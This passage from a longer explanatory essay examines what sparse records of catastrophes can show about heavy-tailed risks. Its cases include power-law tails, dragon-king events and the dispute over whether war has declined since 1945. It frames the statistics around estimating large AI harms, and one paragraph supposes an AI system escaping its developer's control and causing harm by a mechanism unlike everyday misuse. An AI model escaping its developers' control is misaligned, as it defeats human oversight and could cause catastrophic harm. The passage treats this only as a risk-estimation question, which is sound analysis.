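| 0.7 | 0.12% | infinite | about 34,000 |
| 1 | 13% | infinite | about 940 |
| 1.1 | 26% | 550 | about 470 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 150 | 150 |

An onlooker who starts at even odds between exponents of 0.7 and 1.5, then sees 100 events with none above 50u, should favour 1.5 by about 600 to 1. This lowers the onlooker's expected deaths per event from about 17,000 to about 200. Around a quarter of those 200 still come from the 0.7 hypothesis because its average is so large, even though the onlooker now considers it almost certainly false.

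The same record favours a = 1.5 over a = 1.1 by only about 3 to 1. With a = 1.1, the largest 0.1% of events account for more than half of the expected harm. So although the absence of very large events is strong evidence that they are not fairly common, it is only weak evidence against tails in which they are rare but still cause most of the expected harm.

The argument also needs many small events. With only ten events above u, the chance that none exceeds 50u is 51% even when a is 0.7. Under California's definition, AI has no clear events above the threshold, so there is no data for estimating a. An analyst would have to lower u enough to include many smaller harms, and then assume that the same law holds for all sizes from there up to a catastrophe.

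### When small events are a poor guide to large ones

Henderson and colleagues rely on the same assumption to estimate the risk of cyber disasters larger than any so far. They used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, which covered more than 150 incidents with losses below $1 billion and four with larger losses. Events became five to seven times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. They extrapolate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in those years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion, would occur about once every 206 years.

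The claims did not show total economic losses, so Henderson and colleagues ranked incidents by the number of victims, weighted by year. The ranking is only a rough guide to cost. Three of the four billion-dollar incidents ranked highest, but the other, an attack on the software company CDK Global, ranked seventh. The extrapolation also fails if the largest attacks work differently from ordinary ones.

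Some extreme events arise from a different mechanism than the smaller ones. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, calls these events *dragon-kings*. One of his examples comes from recordings of the tiny cracks that form in composite materials under a constant load. The energies of the cracks follow a power law, but the final break, in which one crack grows uncontrollably, releases many times more energy than the largest crack before it. Extrapolating from the smaller cracks would badly underestimate the energy of the break.

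Sornette makes a similar case about stock markets. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or roughly one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, yet many crashes of that size or larger have occurred in recent decades. Sornette attributes these crashes to large losses temporarily becoming dependent on one another. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) reports that extreme market falls are 10 to 100 times more frequent than one would predict from the other 99% of falls.

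The evidence from nuclear accidents is weaker. Wheatley and colleagues found that the four largest radiation releases, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, form a cluster well above what the smaller releases predict. But they had only 15 releases, and the result barely reaches statistical significance. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings. However, the largest event in a power-law sample can look out of place by chance, and *Black swans or dragon kings?* (Janczura and Weron, 2011) introduces a test to distinguish real departures from the power law from this chance variation.

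AI could plausibly have a dragon-king problem, in which the most extreme harms arise through a different mechanism from the smaller ones. Bad medical advice and most AI-assisted theft arise from everyday use, whereas a system that escaped its developer's control might cause harm in a different way. If so, we would learn little about the risk of losing control from even thousands of small harms and no large ones.

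Using a power law with no upper limit causes the opposite error, overstating the largest events. No event can kill more people than are alive, so the true average death toll cannot be infinite. Cirillo and Taleb point out that when the limit lies far above anything yet observed, the data look almost the same with or without it. The average then depends on where the analyst puts the limit. With a = 0.7 and a threshold of 50 deaths, a limit of 8 billion gives an average of about 34,000 deaths, and a limit of 1 million gives about 2,200. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the average yearly damage from nuclear accidents at $1.5 billion if Fukushima is about as bad as an accident can get, and $5.5 billion if one ten times worse is possible.

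The true distribution may also not be a power law. The main alternative is the *lognormal*, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. A lognormal can look like a power law over a wide range, but it eventually falls off faster, and its mean is always finite. For example, a power law with a at 1 and a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 3 can both put about 10% of events above 10u. A record of 100 events would seldom be enough to tell them apart. The power law puts one event in 1,000 above 1,000u, while the lognormal puts about one in 5,000 there. Above a million times u, which is 50 million deaths if u is 50, the power law puts one event in a million and the lognormal about one in 4 billion.

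In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested how much data it takes to tell a power law from other distributions. With artificial samples of about 100 events, their test could not reject a power law even when the numbers came from a lognormal or a thin-tailed exponential distribution. They also examined 24 real data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, but a lognormal could be ruled out for only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web.

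The nuclear data have the same weakness. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) analyses 125 nuclear incidents that each cost more than $10 million and finds tail exponents between 0.40 and 0.78. Those figures make an infinite mean look very likely, but the estimate keeps changing as the threshold rises, and the paper treats a power law as only a possible model. When data are this sparse, Clauset and colleagues advise looking for a reason to expect one form over the other, such as knowledge of how small events grow into large ones.

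## Is the long peace since 1945 statistically unusual?

Too few large AI harms have been recorded to estimate the tail of their distribution, but war has centuries of records and one of the heaviest tails known. No war since 1945 has come near the death toll of the Second World War, and scholars have argued for decades over whether the risk of such a war has fallen or the world has been lucky. Ana and Ben have the same disagreement about AI, but the comparatively quiet period since 1945 is about twenty times as long as AI's record, and there is far more data from before it began.

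The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period the "long peace" in 1986. He meant that the system of states had stayed stable despite the "protracted and devastating limited wars" of the same years, as E-International Relations quotes him. Gaddis also thought that nobody had planned this stability, and Foreign Affairs quotes him as writing that the postwar nations "lucked into" it. This differs from a lucky run of dice rolls, because a world that reaches a safer arrangement by chance is still safer.

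The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a real decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). The book argues that many kinds of violence, from wars to the spanking of children, have fallen over long stretches of history. It treats 1945 as the turning point for war between great powers.

Cirillo and Taleb recall in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* that the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle saw a similar trend in 1858. He declared that war was steadily dying out, after Britain had enjoyed nearly forty years of peace. The century that followed was the most murderous in history. Buckle's mistake shows that forty quiet years can look like a trend even to a careful reader of history, though it does not make Pinker wrong.

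### Wars as random accidents

The standard model that assumes the risk of war hasn't changed comes from the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson. He found that wars from 1820 to 1945 broke out at a constant rate, as a Poisson process, and that their sizes followed a power law, so a single formula covered both border wars and world wars.

Clauset stresses that this model is *stationary*, meaning that the rules that produce wars never change. It still produces long lulls by chance. The economist Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, gives the example of huge wars that occur once every 80 years on average, and notes that a gap of 150 years would not be surprising. In Richardson's model, about 15% of the gaps between such wars would be at least that long.

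### Two thousand years of conflicts

Cirillo and Taleb extended Richardson's question back to antiquity. They listed 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, starting with Boudicca's revolt against the Romans. Half of them killed fewer than 40,000, but the average death toll was just over a million.

Many of these figures are little better than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million deaths. To see how much the uncertainty matters, Cirillo and Taleb created 100,000 alternative histories, drawing each death toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates. They also recalculated the tail after randomly deleting up to a tenth of the larger conflicts. The tail stayed about as heavy in nearly every case.

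Deciding what counts as one war is harder. Historians divide the Mongol invasions into anything from 12 to 55 conflicts, while Pinker treats them as one event lasting more than a century. Combining old wars makes them look deadlier per event than recent ones. To correct for this, Cirillo and Taleb split any conflict longer than 25 years, although an excerpt from their list still shows China's sixty-year Three Kingdoms wars as a single entry.

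The fitted tail exponent of about 0.67 implies an infinite average, so Cirillo and Taleb build in a cap on deaths before calculating the mean. They first scale each toll to today's population, which turns the roughly 73 million deaths of the Second World War into 228 million. Then they stretch the scale with the formula

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

where Y is the scaled toll, L is the threshold and H is the cap, a world population of 7.2 billion. The formula barely alters any war that has actually happened, and 228 million becomes 231 million. But a war that killed half of humanity, 3.6 billion people, becomes 5 billion, and one that killed everybody becomes infinitely large. The stretched numbers have no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit an ordinary unlimited tail to them. Converting the fitted curve back to the real scale gives an average that never includes more deaths than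 there are people.

For conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, their main threshold, this shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths, about 2.1 times the observed average of 17.7 million. The ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.9 at the other thresholds they tried. The choice of cap matters little within reason, since raising it to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only to about 40 million.

The fitted tail matters far more. With the unscaled figures, it implies that one conflict in a thousand kills at least 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity and eleven times the toll of the Second World War. This estimate can't be checked because it extrapolates so far beyond the recorded data.

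### What sixty quiet years are worth

Conflicts in Cirillo and Taleb's list that killed at least 5 million people, without scaling for population, came 93 years apart on average. If the rate never changed, the chance of going 60 years without one is exp(−60/93), or about 52%. For 81 years, the time since 1945, it is about 42%. By the rule of three, we would need about 280 years without such a conflict to reject the old rate.

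These figures also limit how strongly the record can support optimism. If such wars became impossible after 1945, 60 quiet years were certain, while at an unchanged rate they had a 52% chance. The likelihood ratio in favor of impossibility is therefore only about 1.9 to 1, and it is lower for any smaller decline in the rate.

When Cirillo and Taleb scale death tolls to today's population, the average gap shrinks to 35 years. *No peace in our time?*, a critical blog post, considers this figure fairer. With a 35-year average gap, sixty quiet years have an 18% chance if the rate hasn't changed, so they can favor a lower rate over an unchanged one by at most 5.6 to 1.

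The 93-year average is also flawed because the list behind it includes a few mass killings by governments, including those under Stalin and Mao Zedong, as well as wars. Most historians attribute tens of millions of deaths to Mao's rule, which fell during the supposedly quiet period. The average therefore counts some mass killings, while the period since 1945 is quiet only if they are left out.

Cirillo and Taleb also tested the timing of conflicts, using only those since 1500 because older records are too incomplete. The gaps between large conflicts looked like those of a Poisson process, and the numbers in equal intervals of time did not vary enough to reject a constant rate. But *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* also charts the number of conflicts in each 20-year window since 1500, and that number clearly rises. Cirillo and Taleb suspect that historians recorded a larger share of recent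 wars. If so, the same records are weak evidence that the underlying rate stayed constant.

A graph of war deaths that begins with the Second World War will almost inevitably slope downwards, because nearly every later conflict is smaller. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb estimated how steep a slope to expect by simulating 100,000 histories. Each began with a war of that size, followed by conflicts drawn from the fitted tail distribution, and he fitted a straight line to each. The line through the real data falls by about 156,000 scaled deaths per conflict. The simulated slopes had a standard deviation of about 404,000, so the real slope is well within the range expected by chance.

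This result means that the downward line is not evidence of a safer world. It is not evidence against a real decline either, because a few giant wars can shift the artificial slopes by hundreds of thousands of deaths per conflict, and that noise could easily hide a large fall in the true risk.

### The quarrel between Pinker and Taleb

Taleb first attacked Pinker's book in an essay, *The Long Peace is a Statistical Illusion*. Pinker replies in *Fooled by Belligerence* that the long peace is a fact about the past and that he repeatedly denied in his book that great wars had become impossible. He also points out that he warned readers there at length about random clusters and the thick tail of war deaths.

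Pinker agrees that luck could explain the long peace but gives reasons to doubt it. Wars among great powers and developed states fell suddenly, almost to zero. States stopped conquering territory, shortened or ended conscription, and spent a smaller share of their income on their armies. Developed states stopped seriously considering war with one another. Pinker writes that scholars had remarked on many of these changes more than three decades earlier, so nobody picked them out afterwards to explain a lucky run.

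This kind of evidence can show things that a count of wars cannot, but later events have weakened some of it. Pinker's reply lists a Russian invasion of Europe among the events that would be no less likely than before if the long peace were luck. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. European governments have since raised military spending, and several have brought back conscription. France and Germany are no closer to fighting each other, so the evidence remains strong for Western Europe, but it is weaker for the world as a whole.

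Pinker's deepest disagreement with Cirillo and Taleb is about whether the chance of war and the size of the worst war can be judged separately. Pinker holds that war could have become less likely while the worst imaginable war became more destructive, and that asking whether the world is safer overall would then be meaningless. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb call this incoherent. Because extremes dominate a heavy-tailed average, anyone unsure about them must also be unsure about the average. They compare Pinker's position to calling nuclear weapons very safe because the weapons kill only a small percentage of the time.

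Pinker's position is at least coherent, since wars, like nuclear accidents, could become rarer while the worst ones grow larger. A lower rate of war would not show that the expected number of deaths has fallen, and Pinker does not claim that it would. He says that no single number can summarise the expected damage of future wars. The two sides agree more than their tone suggests about what can be inferred from the record.

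Spagat makes three objections to Cirillo and Taleb's argument. First, as of May 2017, they had refused to share their data, so nobody else could check it. Second, they started with a model that has no trend, found that the data did not reject it, and concluded that there is no trend. But failing to reject a model does not show that it is true, and Spagat expects that a model of steadily declining violence after 1945 would survive the same kind of test. Third, they never asked whether the years after 1945 differ from the years before.

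He illustrates the last point with a coin. Suppose it is fair for 500 flips and gives 250 heads, then becomes biased and gives 35 heads in the next 50. The total is 285 heads in 550 flips, only ten more than expected from a fair coin, and no standard test would find anything wrong. But a fair coin gives 35 or more heads in 50 flips only about 0.3% of the time, so anyone who tested the last 50 separately would notice the change. A long, mostly unchanged history can hide a recent break in the same way.

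Spagat thinks the sizes and dates of wars support both sides equally, but that other evidence strongly supports a decline in war. He compares the postwar world to a losing sports team that starts winning just after it hires a celebrated coach and several good players. Anyone predicting its next season from past results alone would be ignoring the most useful information.

### Replaying two centuries of wars

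Clauset made the comparison that Spagat found missing, using data from the Correlates of War project, a standard academic database. The data cover the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The largest is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, the death tolls fit a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars are consistent with Richardson's constant rate.

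Clauset calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. Five large wars began during the long peace, compared with 19 from 1823 to 1939, so the period was not strictly quiet. The earlier count includes the Second World War because Clauset dates wars by when they began.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether this drop is unusual by simulating histories in which the odds of a war being large never change. Each simulated history keeps the 95 real starting dates but gives each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, and the same size can be drawn more than once. A small war of the 1850s might therefore receive the death toll of the Second World War. Clauset generated many of these histories and counted how often they contained a stretch as peaceful as the real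 one.

In 62% of the artificial histories, there was a period as peaceful as the long peace, meaning at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. Periods as violent as 1914 to 1939 were rarer but not extraordinary, with about 11% of the histories having at least ten large wars within 27 years. Two other versions of the simulation gave similar results.

The method treats the whole world as one system and assumes that the size of a war does not depend on its date or on earlier wars. It leaves out civil wars, which were about three times as common, and civilian deaths, because, as Clauset told Nautilus, these vary too much between kinds of war. The pool of sizes includes the wars after 1940, few of which were large, so the artificial histories contain somewhat more quiet stretches than they would if Clauset had drawn only on earlier wars.

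The 62% is also the chance of finding such a stretch anywhere in the 181 years. If someone had chosen the years from 1940 onwards in advance, the relevant figure would be the chance that no more than five of the 24 large wars began in the last 64 years. That chance is about 10% if wars fall at random over the whole period. Nuclear weapons and the United Nations both date from 1945, so there are reasons to single out the 1940s apart from the pattern in the data. But people also chose the date because they had noticed the peace, so the fairest figure is probably between 10% and 62%.

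Whether the peace since 1945 is unusual depends largely on which earlier years count as normal. Ten of the 19 earlier wars began between 1914 and 1939, and the other nine began in the 91 years before that.

| Wars beginning in | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | about 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The postwar count is about half what we would expect from the rate between 1823 and 1939, and is about 5.6 times as likely if that rate halved as if it stayed the same. But if we use only the rate from 1823 to 1913, the count is about 1.35 times as likely under no change as under a halving. The long peace should therefore seem less remarkable to someone who regards the world wars as a freak episode than to someone who regards them as part of the normal pattern.

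### How long the peace would have to last

Clauset also ran the simulation forward, keeping the historical probability that a new war begins in any year and giving each war a random size as before. Clauset then assumed that large wars would continue at the postwar rate of one every 12.8 years, and looked for the date by which 95% of the simulated futures would contain more large wars than that. That date is another 100 to 140 years away. It would have come only a few decades sooner if no large war had begun after 2003, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has already ruled that out.

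If wars remain as frequent and as deadly as in the past, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century. People sometimes quote this figure as a forecast, but it depends on the disputed assumption that the pattern of wars did not change in 1945. Anyone who thinks that nuclear weapons or alliances changed it then has no reason to accept the figure. The estimate also depends heavily on the largest wars, and the 181 years of data include only one of that size.

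The same model also gives a reason to doubt that the process producing wars has stayed constant throughout history. Nautilus reports that Clauset used it to calculate the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths, and found a median of 1,339 years and a 5% chance of less than 400. People have fought wars for much longer than that without one so deadly, so Clauset concludes that the rules governing war must have changed at some point before the past 200 years. This must be right, because fewer than a billion people were alive until about 1800. The change is a problem for estimates that rely on averages going back to the first century.

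Clauset has no firm explanation for why the rate and size of wars look so stable across two centuries, even though population, weapons and the number of states changed enormously. One suggestion is that regional trends cancelled out, with large wars becoming rarer in Europe while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the risk fell for some people, but a worldwide count would not show it.

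Clauset argues that the world's record of wars at least limits how much could have changed since 1945, and that any change "cannot have been a dramatic shift". But if large wars start at random, a count of five in 64 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7. The rate from 1823 to 1939 would have produced about 10.4. The true rate of large wars could therefore have fallen by as much as 85%, or risen by about 10%, and still be consistent with the record.

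## Can a real fall in the risk of war be detected?

The record fits both an 85% fall in the rate of large wars and a small rise, so it is weak evidence for or against a real fall in risk. It would even fit the claim that wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945, since no later war has come near that size.

If a test fails to reject "no change", the strength of that evidence depends on the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a change that really happened. Power is low for rare events, even if we know the old rate exactly. The rule of three tells us how long it takes to notice a fall to zero, but a halving is much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a halving, the period must be long enough for the old rate to produce about 20 events. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average,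 so the period would have to be nearly 1,900 years.

### Counting smaller wars

Smaller wars are more common, so a test with a lower size threshold has more power to detect a change in risk. The thresholds used here range from 500 battle deaths to the size of the Second World War, and the conclusion varies with the threshold.

The political scientist Kristian Gleditsch lists 362 wars, including civil wars, that began between 1816 and 1945, and 212 that began between 1946 and 2007. The Second World War killed the largest share of the world's population in battle, 781 people per 100,000. If each later war independently had a 1 in 362 chance of being that deadly, the same rate as among the earlier wars, the probability that none of the 212 would be is (1 − 1/362)^212, or 56%.

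The 56% is a *p-value*, the chance of a record at least as peaceful as the real one if the risk of war had not changed. The real record contains no wars of that size, so the p-value could not have been any lower, and could not have fallen below the usual 5% limit. The test would have given the same 56% even if such wars had become impossible in 1945.

Lowering the threshold brings in more wars from both periods:

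| Smallest war counted | Wars at least that large, 1816–1945 | Wars at least that large, 1946–2007 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1 | 0 | 56% |
| First World War | 2 | 0 | 31% |
| American Civil War | 3 | 0 | 17% |
| Chinese Civil War, second phase | 3 | 1 | 47% |
| Muslim revolt in Xinjiang, 1864 | 6 | 1 | 13% |
| South Sudan's war of 1983–2005 | 6 | 5 | 86% |

Including one more war can change the result a great deal. The American Civil War killed 52 people per 100,000 and the second phase of the Chinese Civil War killed 51, yet lowering the threshold to include the Chinese war raises the p-value from 17% to 47%. Adding the Korean, Vietnam, Iran-Iraq and South Sudan wars raises it to 86%. The next nine wars down the list all began before 1946, and including them brings it back below 20%. At most thresholds the evidence leans towards a decline, but the decline is never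 significant at the 5% level.

Moving the break from 1945 to 1950 makes the case for a decline much stronger. The list dates wars by when they began, so the change puts the Korean War and the second phase of the Chinese Civil War in the earlier period. The eight largest wars per head of population then all fall before the break. If nothing had changed, the chance that no later war would match the smallest of those eight would be about 1 or 2%.

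This result depends on dividing by population. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel note in *After the Hemoclysm* that two of them had earlier found a fall from 1950 only when they measured deaths per 100,000 people. Van Weezel's *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) also found no decline in the raw sizes of wars. Including civil wars also matters, mainly because it enlarges the sample. Only 136 of Gleditsch's 574 wars were between states, so a test restricted to those has less power.

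### Deaths, or deaths per head?

Deaths per head of population approximate the chance that a random person alive at the time will die in battle. Spagat and colleagues draw an analogy with murder statistics. In 2018 India's murder rate was less than a sixteenth of El Salvador's, but India had more than twelve times as many murders. Someone choosing where to live would want to know the murder rate.

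Critics of per-head figures object that every unit in the data is a human life, so a fall in the share of humanity killed in war is little comfort if the number killed stays high. Cirillo and Taleb have made this objection, and Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) accept that it has force in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*. World population has more than tripled since 1950, so a war today must kill over three times as many people as one in 1950 to count as equally large. If wars stayed the same size while the population grew, the per-head figures would still decline.

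There is a case, though, for expecting more wars as population grows. Richardson assumed that the number of wars should rise roughly as the 0.57th power of population. He found that the number stayed about constant as population grew, and took this as a tentative sign that people had become less warlike.

Raw deaths and deaths as a share of population measure different things, so conclusions drawn from them can differ and both be right. The risk to each person may have fallen even if the process that sets the sizes of wars has not changed. Which measure to use depends on the threshold. The threshold in California's law is a number of people, so raw deaths are the right comparison for it. Forecasters who ask about the death of a tenth of humanity are using a share of population, so the right comparison is deaths relative to population.

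### Letting the data choose the date

The choice between 1945 and 1950 allows wishful thinking, because a researcher who tries many dates will probably find one that looks significant. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

One argument for 1950 as the dividing date doesn't rely on death tolls. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that the Korean War, more than the end of the Second World War, created the Cold War as people remember it, with high military budgets, large armies in Europe and the idea of a limited war. Each side in Korea tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed, with enormous losses. Spagat and colleagues think this taught the great powers to manage their rivalry. Jervis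 wrote long before the statistical dispute, which makes the date less suspicious. But choosing 1950 also places two of the largest postwar wars in the more violent period.

*Change-point analysis* searches for the date instead of assuming it. Fagan and colleagues put the wars in order and consider every way of cutting the sequence into segments. Each segment has a cost, which is low if a single distribution describes its wars well. Each extra cut adds a penalty, because more cuts always improve the fit, even when they only follow noise. The method picks the cuts that minimise

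total cost = (sum of the segment costs) + (penalty for the number of cuts)

Most versions of this method look for a change in the average or the variance. When war sizes have a heavy tail, one giant war can dominate both and produce a false detection of a new era. Fagan and colleagues tested many versions on artificial histories with one real change, and some versions detected more than 50 changes. The version they chose compares the whole distribution of war sizes before and after each possible change point, with extra weight on the largest wars, and does not need a finite average.

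The method was tested on 1,000 artificial histories of 600 wars each, in which the tail exponent rose from 1.05 to 1.55 halfway through. With the better of two penalties, it usually found one change. But only about a third of the changes it reported were within eight wars of the true date, or about three years of real history. A reported date of 1946 is therefore best read as "around the middle of the century".

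False alarms were a bigger problem. In histories with no change at all, the method reported at least one change about 45% of the time under one penalty, and three or more about 64% of the time under the other. Fagan and colleagues therefore trust a date most when the method finds it under both penalties. They treat a burst of changes under one penalty and none under the other as a sign that nothing happened.

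In the full Correlates of War data, which include civil and colonial wars, Fagan and colleagues found changes just before the First World War and just after the Second under both penalties. When they divided by population, they also found possible changes in 1883 and 1994, though the penalties agreed less, and an extra postwar date that they suspect is explained by rapid population growth in the 1950s. The dates were less clear in Gleditsch's raw data, but the same adjustment gave a firm change in 1994. Across all their analyses, the possible changes cluster in the 1830s, between 1910 and 1950, and in the 1990s. They found no change in wars in which no state took part.

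Fagan and colleagues see a change for the worse around 1910 and one for the better around 1946 as evidence of a "great violence" between those dates, which is not quite the long peace that Pinker describes. On their reading, the years since 1945 could be a return to the nineteenth-century pattern instead of something new, and someone estimating future risk should worry that another great violence could begin.

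### The case for 1950

A group in Oslo found a change in the same 95 wars between states that Clauset had used. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all the wars, while Clauset's main tests concerned the large ones. Slides from the University of Oslo give a formula of the kind they used, in which the chance that a war kills no more than z people is

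P(Z ≤ z) = [w/(1 + w)]^α, where w = ((z − 1000)/μ)^θ

Here the smallest war on the list has 1,000 deaths, μ sets the typical size, and α adjusts the shape among smaller wars. For very large wars, the chance of exceeding z is about α/w, a power law with tail exponent θ. The formula thus keeps the heavy tail but also uses data from ordinary wars, which are much more common.

*Wars and Whales* (Cunen, 2018) describes how the group searches for the date. For each candidate date, they fit one curve to the wars before it and another to the wars after it, then measure how well the two curves together fit the data. Their estimate is the date with the best fit. They then simulate many histories to see which other dates could plausibly be the true one.

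The best estimate for the date of the change was 1950, but the simulations left a wide range of other dates possible. The group's first analysis had put it at 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told Apollon, the university's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

The method assumes that exactly one abrupt change occurred, so it returns a date even for a series with no change. To guard against this, the group also estimated how large the change was. They found that the size exceeded by a quarter of wars was significantly smaller after 1950 than before. Cunen writes that they should perhaps also have tested first whether there was any change at all, and describes the work as a way of generating hypotheses.

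This measure of change explains much of the disagreement with Clauset. It is the number of battle deaths that a quarter of wars exceed, which is in the tens of thousands. That number can fall substantially while the chance of another world war stays the same, because the formula extrapolates from common wars to giant ones. The Oslo result is good evidence that typical wars between states became smaller. How far it applies to the largest wars depends on the curve used to extrapolate.

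### A list with more than twice as many wars

Both Clauset and the Oslo group relied on the Correlates of War list of wars between states, which Spagat and colleagues consider badly skewed. For the years before the League of Nations, the list leaves out any war in which Britain and France did not recognise both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it shows China at peace until 1884, decades after the Opium Wars.

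Spagat and colleagues instead use Project Mars, the political scientist Jason Lyall's database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. A war counts as conventional if military organisations fought each other directly and at least 500 people died on the battlefield. In the Correlates of War list, wars began half as often in the nineteenth century as later, but in Project Mars they began nearly twice as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950. The long peace looks ordinary in Clauset's data because the nineteenth century appears calm there, but that calm may largely reflect whose wars European governments recognised.

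In the Project Mars data, about 1.34 wars began each year from 1800 to 1950. At that rate, about 82 wars would have begun in the 61 years from 1951 to 2011. Only 49 did, and the chance of so few at the earlier rate is below 0.01%. For wars that killed more than 4,178 soldiers, the median size, about 40 were expected and 28 occurred, and the chance of so few is about 3%. Among the largest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues find no good evidence of a slowdown.

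They also calculate the power of their tests. For events about as frequent as above-median wars, a real 30% slowdown would produce a significant result less than half the time. The tests would probably miss a slowdown of 10 or 20% even if they counted wars of all sizes. Their failure to find a decline among the largest wars is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

But the counts themselves show no sign of a decline. Ten wars that began between 1800 and 1950 killed more than 100,000 soldiers each, and so did four that began between 1951 and 2011. Both rates are about one every 15 years. Seven of the first ten wars began in the first half of the twentieth century, and the rate since 1951 is about half the rate for that period. So for wars of this size, the answer again depends on whether the nineteenth century belongs in the comparison, but here including it removes the decline.

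The data also stop in 2011. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since caused more than 100,000 military deaths, and Ethiopia's war in Tigray may have too. Adding only Ukraine brings the total to five such wars in the 76 years from 1951 to 2026, still about one every 15 years.

Adjusting for population again strengthens the case for decline. The tests then reject "no change" even when limited to wars with more than 2.7 battle deaths per 100,000 people, or about 200,000 deaths at today's world population.

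### How the prior affects the answer

Spagat and colleagues estimate the probability that war has declined, which a p-value does not give. They start with a gamma prior for the rate at which wars began after 1950, centred on the rate before 1950, and update it with the later wars. They then draw pairs of rates at random, one from the prior and one from the posterior. The posterior rate is lower in 91% of pairs. If they centre the prior on the rate from 1900 to 1950, when about 1.04 wars began each year, the figure drops to 79%.

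These numbers are lower than one might expect from the tiny p-value, mostly because of the prior. The prior is broad, so a draw from it is sometimes very low, and it also keeps the posterior closer to the old rate. If we estimate both rates from the counts alone, the probability that the later rate is lower exceeds 99.9%. For wars with more than 100,000 deaths, the same calculation gives about even odds.

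Spagat and colleagues find a similar pattern. The probability of a decline is high when they include small wars, but it falls towards 50% as they raise the size threshold, and below 50% for some measures of the largest wars. There are so few large wars that the posterior stays close to the prior. A reader who thinks that nuclear weapons or the lessons of Korea made great wars less likely could reasonably choose a prior that favours a decline, and Spagat and colleagues provide an online tool for trying other priors. But a high probability of decline among the largest wars would then come mostly from the historical argument rather than the data.

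Project Mars also leaves out purely guerrilla wars. If some rebels who would once have raised armies now fight in small bands, part of the decline is a shift from conventional to guerrilla war. Spagat and colleagues claim a decline only in conventional war, and they know of no purely unconventional war deadly enough to rank among the ten largest.

### Soldiers who survive their wounds

Another objection is that soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them, so counts of the dead exaggerate the decline of war. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made this argument in 2014, and later with Paul Poast. A war that would have killed 1,200 soldiers in 1850 might kill 800 today, and would then be left out of a list that includes only wars with at least 1,000 deaths.

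Spagat and colleagues accept that better medicine has reduced deaths in war, at least in rich countries, but they consider this part of the decline, not a flaw in the evidence. They note that deaths in childbirth also fell largely because of better medicine, and that this fall was real. Their reply answers Fazal if the question is how many people die, but not if it is whether governments have become less willing to fight. A war that kills or wounds the same number of people shows the same willingness, however many of the wounded survive.

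Better medical care cannot explain the absence of another world war. Even if modern care had saved two-thirds of the soldiers killed in the Second World War, more than 5 million would still have died in battle, several times the toll of the Korean War. Medical advances matter most for small and medium-sized wars, where the statistical evidence of a decline is strongest.

Counting only battle deaths can also hide a decline. In every war before the Second World War, more American soldiers died of infectious disease than of enemy action. Project Mars records about 100,000 soldiers killed in action in China's Taiping Rebellion (1850–64), but historians usually put the total death toll in the tens of millions. Measured by battle deaths alone, one of the deadliest catastrophes in history looks like merely a large war.

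### Great powers, small conflicts and escalation

A narrower definition of war allows a much longer record. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) covers wars among Western European great powers since 1495 and finds a sustained decline in how often they began, starting well before 1945. If this is right, nuclear weapons cannot be the whole explanation. A test that puts the break in 1945 would also understate the change, because its pre-1945 baseline would already include part of the decline.

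A fall in the number of great-power wars is weaker evidence of a lower risk of war than it may seem. The nineteenth century had two long stretches without such a war before the First World War began.

Counts that include small conflicts suggest the opposite. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which includes any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any earlier year since 1946. This does not contradict Project Mars, which counts the start of conventional wars with at least 500 battle deaths and ends in 2011. But a claim that war has declined since 1950 needs to specify the kind of war.

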